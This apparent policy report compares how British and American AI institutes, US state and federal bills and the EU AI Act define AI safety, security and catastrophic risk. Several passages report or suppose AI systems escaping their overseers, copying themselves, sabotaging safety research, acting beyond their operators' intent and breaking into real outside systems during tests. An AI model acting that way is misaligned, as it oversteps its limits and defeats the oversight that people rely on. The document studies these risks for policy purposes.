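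Much of the AI Security Institute's work involves no attacker. It built a set of 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, under a £27 million programme. Two months later it published tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and a paper on making them less inclined to flatter users. It also studies emotional dependence on chatbots, some of which have influenced young people towards self-harm. This harm is already happening, so the renaming did not simply put catastrophes ahead of everything else.

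The institute remained well staffed and funded. By mid-2026, it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to the AI Security Institute's *About*. Its interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, but its leading scientists came from AI companies and Oxford University.

Bias clearly lost priority, though perhaps less than the table suggests. The 2023 document was a plan, so Kyle may have cancelled planned work more than a working programme. Ministers had also begun to direct the subject elsewhere before the institute existed. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* left misinformation, bias and discrimination to other international and domestic processes, while adding that this was not meant to minimise them.

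Kyle (2025) gave a similar answer in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science and technology committee. His department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of solutions to discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance (ways to check that organisations use AI responsibly). Supporting solutions is a weaker commitment than testing the most advanced models, and this division of labour, which could have been sensible, depended on a department that a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up in July 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* reassigns AI strategy, online safety and the institute itself, which went to the Cabinet Office, but does not mention the programmes on bias. They may well continue somewhere, but without a statutory duty nobody had to make sure that they did.

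No statute constrained Kyle either, so he could change the institute's priorities in a speech and explain them to Onwurah ten days later. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* reported that the government had promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. Clark, a junior minister, was asked in July 2025 whether it would receive statutory powers, and answered that expert regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords was still asking about "the promised AI Bill", in a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

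Oversight has been patchy since. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that the institute had taken almost two months to answer its request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when members were unavailable. Such delays matter because Tucker's tests require a legislature that can oversee an agency.

The word "safety" has meanwhile returned. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, Burnham promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), in The Straits Times, reported that the institute was "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.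 This is the classic worry of AI safety researchers, and it reached the prime minister through a body that had dropped the word from its name. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, without using either "safety" or "security".

### The American institute

The American institute also dates from November 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* records that the Biden administration placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, after an executive order on AI. Its original tasks were to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to help researchers study known harms and emerging risks.

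In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it would concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also wanted it to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Defending an industry from regulators is an unusual task for a safety body, and it shows how much a body's remit can change when it is renamed. As in Britain, the change needed no vote, because an administration had created the institute and no statute fixed its purpose.

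Axios had reported in February 2025 that the institute might soon lose staff, but it kept its central function, testing models before release. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, CAISI had agreements to do this with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The tests assess the models' capabilities and what those capabilities mean for national security.

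The administration's interest in such testing grew after April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, a restricted release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order under which future models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Such an order would have required someone to define what "safe" meant and what counted as proof. The order that the White House issued in June established only a voluntary framework through which companies can give the government access to models before release, so no official had to decide whether a model was safe enough.

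On 12 June the government did use a different kind of compulsion, an export control directive that blocked access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for anyone who was not a US citizen. The member of the House of Lords who asked about the AI Bill complained that Donald Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply, and had gone from no regulation to total control. Export controls are an old and powerful national security tool, and they sort people by nationality. The directive shut out British cancer researchers along with foreign spies, but it did nothing to stop American criminals. An official whose job was to reduce harm from the models would probably have restricted access on a different basis.

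### A definition of security with no death count

An amendment filed in the House of Representatives on 18 June 2026 shows what a legal definition of AI security might contain. Latta (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed to let companies share information about dangerous models, and even agree to delay releasing them, without breaking antitrust law. Competitors who agree to hold back a product would normally risk prosecution as a cartel. The exemption would apply only to a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", which the text defines as the potential for AI to do any of the following:

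- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause a loss of control over it, in a way that is reasonably likely to have a significant impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety;
- substantially reduce the ability of those responsible for an AI system to monitor, contain or shut it down;
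- improve AI capabilities autonomously, or help to, in a way that creates a reasonable risk of any of the outcomes above;
- fall into the hands of certain rival countries, or be developed by them, in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- be vulnerable to theft, copying or tampering that would create a substantial risk of the earlier outcomes or benefit those countries.

The state bills that CSIS compared define catastrophe by high numbers of deaths or sums of money. Latta's definition has no such threshold. This is an advantage because a model that learns to evade its overseers is dangerous before it has hurt anyone, and an official could recognise the problem without estimating a death toll. The disadvantage is that the definition relies instead on words such as "substantially" and "significant". For example, a chatbot that explains a standard laboratory technique helps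 a weapon-maker a little, but the definition doesn't specify how much help counts as substantial.

The definition also ignores the boundary that *AI Safety vs. AI Security* tries to draw. By that paper's account, a system that resists shutdown because its training went wrong is a safety failure, since nobody attacked it, but Latta counts it as a security risk. A model in the hands of a rival country could also count as one, even if it worked as its makers intended. The list omits unfair lending and wrongful arrests, and fraud and sexual deepfakes would count only if they led to one of the listed outcomes.

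Under the amendment, companies would be the first to apply these words. Before coordinating any delay, they would have to notify the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission, naming the risk and the limits they proposed. Either authority could ask a court to stop them if it thought they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restraining competition, and in a lawsuit the companies would have to prove their good faith. These checks are fairly strong, but the notices would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public could not see which risks the companies had invoked. Such secrecy is common in security work, and it makes it much harder for outsiders to do the monitoring that Tucker's theory relies on.

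### One word for both

In Chinese, one word, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so a regulator can use it without choosing between them. In China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, the word also has a political meaning. The measures require an *anquan* assessment for public services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and they forbid content that undermines national unity or social stability. An official can therefore treat a chatbot's political answers and its technical faults as parts of one problem.

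Democracies can do something similar. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. Checking a foreign model for propaganda is very different from censoring a domestic one. Still, both governments made political content a matter for their AI safety or security officials, and the meaning of "security" required neither decision. A legislature that wrote "keep AI secure" into a mandate would have to define security as carefully as it would safety.

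### How much the renamings prove

The British case is good evidence that ministers can change a body's priorities without a vote, since Kyle removed one subject and expanded another in a single announcement. It is weaker evidence that the new name caused the change, because a minister could have told the institute to spend less time on bias under the old name. The new name may have made the decision easier to explain, or it may only have publicized it.

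Both countries kept testing for weapons and cyberattacks, and Britain also kept its work on loss of control. Perhaps people who disagree about AI safety in general agree about these dangers. The work may also have continued because of events. The British AI minister told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He also described several incidents that summer in which AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. Ministers of almost any outlook would have wanted someone to study these developments. By October, British ministers were considering whether to cover loss of control through a cyber security bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), although an AI system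 could escape its overseers without a hacker being involved.

There are also only two cases, and they are not independent. The governments are close allies, renamed their institutes within four months of each other, and were both keen at the time to show that they favoured growth. More importantly, neither institute could block a model. Companies had little reason to fight over which research topics officials chose, because they lost little either way. A regulator that could keep a product off the market would face lawsuits and lobbying over every item on its list, and agreement about which dangers to study might break down once the regulator had to decide which models to ban.

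A legislature has most reason to write into statute the subjects that ministers find easiest to drop. The institute would probably have kept working on weapons and cyberattacks without a statute. To ensure that it also tested models for bias, whoever was in office, Parliament would have had to require this by law.

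## How American bills define catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish their plans for managing "catastrophic risk" and to report some incidents to the state. The statute itself specifies which harms count, in a long definition of the term. New York has since adopted that definition almost word for word, and members of Congress have built bills on it. It is therefore a good test of whether careful drafting can settle what a bare duty to "ensure safety" leaves to officials.

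Under the enacted text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a public archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

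- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

### What each clause covers

The words "foreseeable and material" concern how likely the harm is, and the act defines neither term. "Foreseeable" excludes harms that nobody could have anticipated, and "material" presumably excludes chances too small to matter. In the earlier example, a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of helping someone to start an epidemic that kills 100 million people. That death toll is two million times the threshold, but the act sets no minimum probability, so it is unclear whether the chance is material.

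It is also unclear whose foresight counts. A company that tests its models thoroughly will foresee more dangers than one that avoids testing. The act limits the advantage of avoiding tests by requiring large developers to describe how they assess their models, but it doesn't prescribe the tests.

Because the list of activities includes storage and use as well as deployment, a company can pose a catastrophic risk without selling anything. It might keep an unreleased model on badly protected servers, or let the model run its own research with too little supervision. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default.

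"Materially contribute" is a looser test than "cause". If a terrorist group grows and releases a pathogen, the developer can still fall within the definition if its model helped enough. The act does not define how much help is enough. Lawyers could disagree about whether a model meets the test if it fixes one failed step in a process of twenty, or saves the group six months on a project it would have finished anyway.

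People often misquote the thresholds. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a summary for senators, describes one as more than 50 deaths, but serious injuries count equally, so an attack that killed nobody and seriously injured 51 people would qualify. The act doesn't define "serious injury", so it is unclear whether severe mental illness counts. The casualty and property thresholds can't be combined, so an attack that killed 40 people and did $900 million in damage would meet neither. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data counts. A fall in the value of shares does not, so a cyberattack that wiped $100 billion off the stock market without damaging any property would not meet the property threshold.

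The list of qualifying model conduct probably excludes more incidents than the numerical thresholds do. Suppose a hospital chain lets a frontier model set drug doses under its pharmacists' supervision, and a flaw in the model kills 200 patients in one night. The model has not helped with a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and a mistaken dose is not murder or assault. Unless a court treated the malfunction itself as an escape from the user's control, the deaths would fall outside the definition. This is a strange result for a safety law, since safety engineers mostly study accidents, and it arises because the drafters chose to list crimes that people commit on purpose.

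The requirement that no human be overseeing the model has a similar effect. A gang that directs a model to write ransomware and picks the targets itself is overseeing the model, so its attacks don't count under the second item however much they cost.

The act then excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form without using a foundation model, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models. The second is risk from lawful federal government activity, which would include lawful military uses. The third is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This last exclusion adds little, since the definition already requires a material contribution.

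### How the wording changed

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier written SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. An early version, as described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, used the term "hazardous capability" for a model's ability to enable mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage in ways that would be significantly harder without it. A later version, quoted in JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*, used the term "critical harm" instead. It did not specify a number for "mass casualties", and its list of harms ended with other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity". Someone would have had to decide whether, for instance, a month without electronic payments was as grave as a chemical attack. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so that decision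 could have kept a product off the market.

SB 53 has no such catch-all, but its definition changed substantially in the summer of 2025. A July staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), gives a threshold of more than 100 people harmed through a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The list of dangerous capabilities included carrying out a cyberattack or helping with one, and serious or violent felonies in general. In the committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the threshold is 50 people. But the definition no longer covered schemes, courses of conduct, help with cyberattacks or most of the felonies, and the exclusions had been added.

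The definition had therefore become wider in one respect and narrower in several. The later text could cover an explosion that killed 60 people, which the earlier text excluded. But it no longer covered a month of linked attacks that killed 110 people in total and never more than 20 at once, which could have counted before.

New York began with a different definition. The RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the threshold as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The New York State Senate's text from early 2025 already included the alternative threshold of $1 billion in damage. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 6953--B*, harm that another person committed with a model's help counted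 against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole article and adopted California's definition, giving companies a single definition for two large states. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026),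 Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Although the amendment was intended to make the law more specific, it deleted the law's most specific passage on causation, leaving the phrase "materially contribute" to set the causal standard.

The federal bills use the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated the first as a discussion draft in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) omitted "materially contribute" and "single incident", and required only that the harm occur "as a result of" what the model did. It also had no exclusion for falling share prices. Seven weeks later, Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) restored all three. It also added cyber weapons to the list of weapons, which covers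 some of the attacks by human hackers that California had dropped. Both federal texts replaced California's "expert-level" help with help that "is not publicly available".

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Distinctive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Also covered other harms of comparable severity |
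| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Counted a scheme or course of conduct as well as a single incident |
| SB 53, enacted September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Single incident only |
| RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Three conditions for harm that another person commits |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | California's definition |
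| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No single-incident rule and no "materially contribute" |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Single incident; adds cyber weapons |

### Why 50 people

The committee's two legislative analyses explain the list of dangers better than they explain the numbers. Both rely on a group of experts that Newsom convened after his veto, who advised policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The committee's staff wrote that a search engine might point someone to facts about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model could pull the facts together and guide the person through making one. This focus on marginal risk explains why the definition includes weapons and autonomous crimes but excludes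 public information.

The July analysis describes the threshold of 100 people as high, chosen so that the bill would capture "only the most dire situations". The September analysis lists thirteen ways in which amendments had narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. The list does not include the drop from 100 people to 50, which widened the bill, and the analysis gives no reason for that change. The lower number may have been exchanged for the removal of the words "scheme, or course of conduct", but this is a guess.

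Nobody wrote down a reason for choosing 50. Every numerical threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a speed limit of 30 is not much easier to defend than one of 28. Elected politicians set or approved this number, as Tucker asks. But an unexplained threshold is harder to apply when a case falls near it. A judge who knew why the legislature chose 50 would have some basis for deciding, say, whether two explosions an hour apart are one incident.

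### Five cases

**An engineered pathogen.** Someone with little training uses a frontier model to make a virus, releases it in an airport and kills thousands. The drafters had this case in mind, and it meets most of the definition easily, with a weapon, a single release and far more than 50 deaths. The exclusion for public information is harder to apply. Every fact that the model supplied may be in some published paper, and a developer could argue that the model only saved its user a long search. The committee's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, because the committee saw the gathering and explaining of scattered facts as the new danger. The phrase "substantially similar form" is loose enough to allow either reading.

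The term "expert-level" is also a problem. A novice may gain most from answers to basic questions, such as why a culture keeps dying in the lab, and no expert would call that expert help. The FRONTIER Act's wording handles this better because it depends on whether the help was available elsewhere, even if it was basic.

An AI agent could escape its developer's control and, over a year, poison the water supply of ten towns, killing 30 people in each. Although 300 people would die, on a plain reading there would be no catastrophe, because no single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Real disasters usually injure people as well, and 21 serious injuries in any one town would bring that incident over the threshold. A prosecutor could also argue that the ten poisonings were a single incident with one cause, or that a much larger poisoning was foreseeable after the third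 town. The second argument seems quite strong, because the definition covers risks as well as completed disasters.

California's July 2025 text could have counted the poisonings in the ten towns together as a course of conduct, and the June 2026 federal draft did not rule out combining them. The enacted law partly makes up for not combining them by setting a lower threshold for reporting. Developers must tell the state about any loss of control over a frontier model that causes even one death or bodily injury, so each poisoning would be a "critical safety incident" even though none would count as a catastrophe.

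**Suicides linked to chatbots.** Suppose investigators link 500 suicides to long conversations with one company's model. These deaths are outside the definition for two independent reasons. First, each is a separate incident. Second, encouraging a suicide, which criminal law usually treats separately from murder, is not among the listed crimes, and the model has not evaded control if it was responding as its makers trained it to. The number of deaths makes no difference. The definition would also exclude the smaller number that divided the two officials at the start of the report, so the official who wanted to clear the model would have been right about the law.

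A biased system that denied a million people $1,200 each in benefits would cause a loss of $1.2 billion. The July 2025 text referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which might have covered this loss, and the enacted wording might still cover it if a benefit counts as intangible property. But whether the loss is covered hardly matters, because wrongly refusing a claim is not theft and the system has not evaded anyone's control. If a federal agency ran the system lawfully, the exclusion for government activity would also apply. Many such systems are also far too small to be frontier models.

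Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and did not try to hide what they did. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

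These events resemble what the legislature considers a catastrophe, except that they are smaller. A model that breaks into a company on its own initiative is carrying out a cyberattack, arguably with no meaningful human oversight. If the attack injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion, it is not a catastrophe, though it could be evidence that a catastrophic attack is foreseeable. It would probably not be a critical safety incident in California either, because developers must report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the provision on deceptive models covers only deception aimed at the developer. The July 2025 text also covered loss of control that damaged property. The FRONTIER Act as introduced lists loss of control as an incident without requiring injury, so it would be much more likely to cover a break-in like these.

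The definition therefore clearly excludes the suicides and the benefits case, and fairly clearly includes the pathogen. The poisonings and the break-ins are harder because they involve the kind of danger it covers, but on too small a scale. People disagree most about whether the two clearly excluded cases are matters of "safety", but an official applying the definition would not have to settle that, because the legislature has already decided that neither bias nor suicide is a catastrophic risk.

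### Similar methods, different targets

The CSIS comparison of frontier AI rules found that laws agree on how to govern but not on what to govern. California and New York, for example, both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. They differ on details such as the deadline for reporting incidents, which is normally 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

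These two states now also agree on what to govern, because New York gave up its own definition. The divergence looks smaller than it did in 2025, but other legislatures may widen it again. Illinois lawmakers have their own frontier bill, SB 315, and the June and July drafts in Congress show how much a definition can change while its numbers stay the same. A company could comply with all of these texts using one set of procedures, yet the same ten poisonings could count as a catastrophe under one text and not under another.

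CSIS found that legislators copied each other's procedures relatively easily but kept rewriting the passages about which harms matter. One would expect this if those passages contain the value choices, and it fits poorly with the idea that the hard part of AI regulation is technical.

Companies can avoid the difficulty by leaving the key term vague. OpenAI's policy blueprint of June 2026 would direct attention to "severe risk", and the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, criticised it for not defining the term. California's SB 53 avoids that criticism because it defines catastrophic risk precisely. The institute also objected that narrowing safety to extreme risks is itself a consequential choice, and this applies equally to SB 53. A legislature that defines catastrophe precisely is still choosing to leave out harms such as 500 suicides, although voters can read the definition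 and hold the legislature responsible for it.

Whether the narrowing is a good choice depends on what other laws do. SB 53 doesn't prevent California from regulating chatbots or biased benefit systems separately, but it doesn't require anyone to do so. Ministers can easily drop a subject that nobody has a legal duty to cover, as they did with the British institute.

### The price of a computation threshold

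All of these definitions apply only to frontier models, which the laws identify as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is useful because it spares small firms, a company can estimate the figure before it starts training, and nobody has to judge whether a model seems dangerous.

But computation is an increasingly unreliable proxy for danger. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the computation used. A law written for the most capable models therefore misses many of the models that a leading company released that year.

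SB 53's whistleblower protections oddly cover more models than its duties to publish and report. Those duties concern "frontier models", so the act does not require a developer to publish an assessment of a highly capable model that falls below the act's compute threshold. The whistleblower section, however, defines catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model made by a frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold. An employee of such a company could therefore warn the attorney general about a smaller model and be protected, although the company had no duty to publish anything about the danger. A company that had never started to train a model above the threshold would be outside the act altogether.

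Newsom gave this problem as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, writing that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. The experts he convened thought that computation might work best as a first filter, an inexpensive way to find companies that deserve a closer look. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce similarly objected to SB 53's revenue threshold, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build risky models. The original RAISE Act partly addressed these concerns. According to Hunton, it covered some smaller models that a developer had trained on the outputs of a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The definitions in the amended act contain no such provision.

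No official or agency can update SB 53's computation threshold if it goes out of date. Under one version of SB 1047, described in an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a new state office would have set the amount of computation from 2027. SB 53 at first gave the attorney general a similar power to update which developers it covered. Under the final act, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them. The department may propose a test based on what models can do, so its first report could recommend dropping the computation threshold.

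Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, an under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it. Yet the bill also requires the under secretary to set the threshold at the level that best captures the models that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. If developers learn to train an equally dangerous model with a sixth of the computation, that level falls, but the under secretary cannot lower the threshold to match. The restriction has a respectable purpose, which is to stop an agency from extending its own reach to thousands of small companies without a vote. But it also means that the law's coverage can only shrink as training becomes more efficient.

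California's legislature kept the job of updating the computation figure for itself and left the meaning of "material" to others, which seems to be the wrong way round. How much computation a dangerous model needs is largely a technical question, and the answer changes faster than legislatures usually act. Once a legislature has decided which harms count, updating the figure is close to the ideal task for experts under Tucker's tests.

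### Who applies the definition

Large developers are the first to apply California's definition of catastrophic risk. Each must publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose such a risk, but it chooses them itself, without state approval. The attorney general can sue a large developer that publishes nothing, makes misleading statements, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The act does not penalise a company for creating a catastrophic risk, so courts might not have to decide what "foreseeable and material" means for years. New York's Department of Financial Services may interpret the phrase sooner, since Davis Wright Tremaine describes its power to make rules under the amended RAISE Act as broad.

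Business groups objected to some of this vagueness while SB 53 was before the legislature. The bill protected employees who reported a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. The groups called such terms "inherently subjective" and asked for a bright line. Their objection is fair, but a bright line for probability would need a number, such as one chance in 100,000 a year, and a method for estimating it that both companies and courts would trust. No such method exists for a model that might help to start an epidemic.

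Judges have long decided questions of foreseeability and causation in ordinary negligence cases, such as whether a landlord should have foreseen a fire or whether a driver's mistake contributed to a crash, and few people regard this as policymaking. Much of what SB 53 leaves open is similar. The exception is how small a chance of mass death must be before it is no longer material. More evidence would help to estimate the chance, but whether to tolerate it is a value choice. The FRONTIER Act suggests how large that choice could become, since it involves deciding whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

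California's definition is thus good evidence against the strongest form of the fourth premise, that no statute can settle enough in advance. It specifies which harms count, how severe they must be and, for the most part, how they must come about. But it has not yet been tested as grounds for blocking a model, because it only determines what companies must write down and report. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would both have prohibited the deployment of some models, and neither prohibition took effect. If a regulator could use California's definition to keep a profitable model off the market, the company's lawyers would contest its undefined words, including "material".

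## How the European Union defines unacceptable and systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers much more of what people call AI safety than the American laws do. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, settled some of the disputed value choices in the Act's text and left others to officials, outside experts and companies.

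Article 1 sets out the Act's purposes, which the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) restates. They are to improve the EU's internal market, promote trustworthy AI, support innovation, and ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection.

Tucker would want these purposes ranked, but the Act does not rank them. Suppose a hospital's AI system finds more tumours than its doctors do, but misses more of them in patients from one ethnic minority. An official could cite Article 1 to approve the system for the sake of health and innovation, or to block it for the sake of equality. When the legislature amended the article in July 2026, it only widened the group of companies that the innovation measures should favour.

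### Probability, severity and rights

*Article 3* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This definition works well for injuries. If a surgical robot cuts an artery in one of 10,000 operations, an engineer can compare that rate with the rate for human surgeons.

Assessing risk by probability and severity works less well for rights. If a city's police scan the faces of a million passers-by with live cameras, an official can estimate the probability of wrongful arrest from the system's error rate. But everyone who walks past loses privacy, even if the system never makes a mistake. The probability of that harm is 100%, so the assessment depends entirely on severity, which has no obvious unit. One person may think that a million brief scans add up to an enormous harm, and another that they are still trivial.

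European courts usually assess interference with rights differently, by asking whether it serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. The European Union's legislature applied this test to its own ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it accepted that the ban interferes with freedom of expression but argued that the interference is justified and proportionate. Probability and severity can help show how much an interference harms people, but whether the reasons for it are good enough is a value judgment.

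Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, proposed a fuller test. It defined a "significant risk" by its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and by its ability to affect individuals or groups. The final Act has no such definition. Even with one, an official would have had to decide how much weight to give each factor.

### The banned practices

The Act's highest category is "unacceptable risk". Despite the name, nobody has to calculate the risk of each system, because the legislature listed the practices it wanted to ban. The Act's preamble, which *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) quotes, justifies the bans by saying that such practices contradict values including human dignity, equality and democracy. The European Union's *Article 5*, in its 2024 version, prohibited eight:

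- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the same threshold of harm;
- scoring people on their behaviour or character, if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
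- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation;
- identifying people in public places with live facial recognition or similar technology for law enforcement, with exceptions.

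Only the first two bans require significant harm. A company that builds a facial recognition database by collecting images indiscriminately breaks the law even if nobody misuses it.

The legislature also used the list to rank some of the purposes that Article 1 leaves unranked. For example, it put safety ahead of privacy in the rule on emotion recognition at work. An employer could in principle use AI to read workers' emotions to prevent an accident, but may not use it to find out which workers seem bored.

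The ban on live facial recognition resulted from hard bargaining. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021 with three exceptions: searching for victims of crime, preventing terrorist attacks and other imminent threats to life, and finding people suspected of certain serious offences. Parliament voted in 2023 for a ban without exceptions. National governments wanted to keep the exceptions, and the final text restored all three in a narrower form. Police may search for a suspect only if the offence is one of sixteen listed kinds, such as murder or terrorism, and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three in the original proposal. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

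Evidence could not settle whether the figure should be four years or three. Politicians who answer to voters chose it as a compromise, and Tucker thinks such choices belong with them. The Act still leaves some room for interpretation. Its definition of "real-time" identification includes "limited short delays", so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a moment, but it does not specify how long a short delay can be.

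### What the bans leave to officials

The Act does not define "significant harm" either. The European Commission reviewed the list of bans in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) and concluded that the bans on manipulation and exploitation might cover AI tools for fraud if victims suffer significant financial harm. It said it would watch how the member states interpret this. Losing €500 could leave one victim unable to pay the rent and hardly affect another. A national authority has to decide whose loss sets the standard, and authorities in different countries may decide differently.

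The Commission published guidelines on the bans in February 2025 to reduce such differences. The guidelines are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, advises that Article 5 requires case-by-case assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission accepts that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation. Officials therefore interpret the bans first, but a company can challenge their interpretation in court.

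The same two bans might cover some of the harms California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. Several stakeholders and one member state raised self-help chatbots, and the European Commission thought the most harmful ones could already be illegal. The bans might therefore cover the 500 suicides in the earlier hypothetical case. Investigators would still have to show that the chatbot manipulated its users or exploited their vulnerabilities, and a company could reply that its model had simply given bad advice.

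The Commission cannot add a ban by itself, because only new legislation can change Article 5. It can add uses to the Act's second category, "high risk", which covers systems that companies may sell if they meet certain requirements. But each added use must fall within one of eight areas that the legislature chose, and must be at least as risky as the uses already listed. This division is sensible by Tucker's standards, because the legislature kept the largest value choices and gave officials a benchmark for the smaller ones. Officials must still make some judgements about values, such as when they compare a wrongful arrest with a wrongly refused insurance policy.

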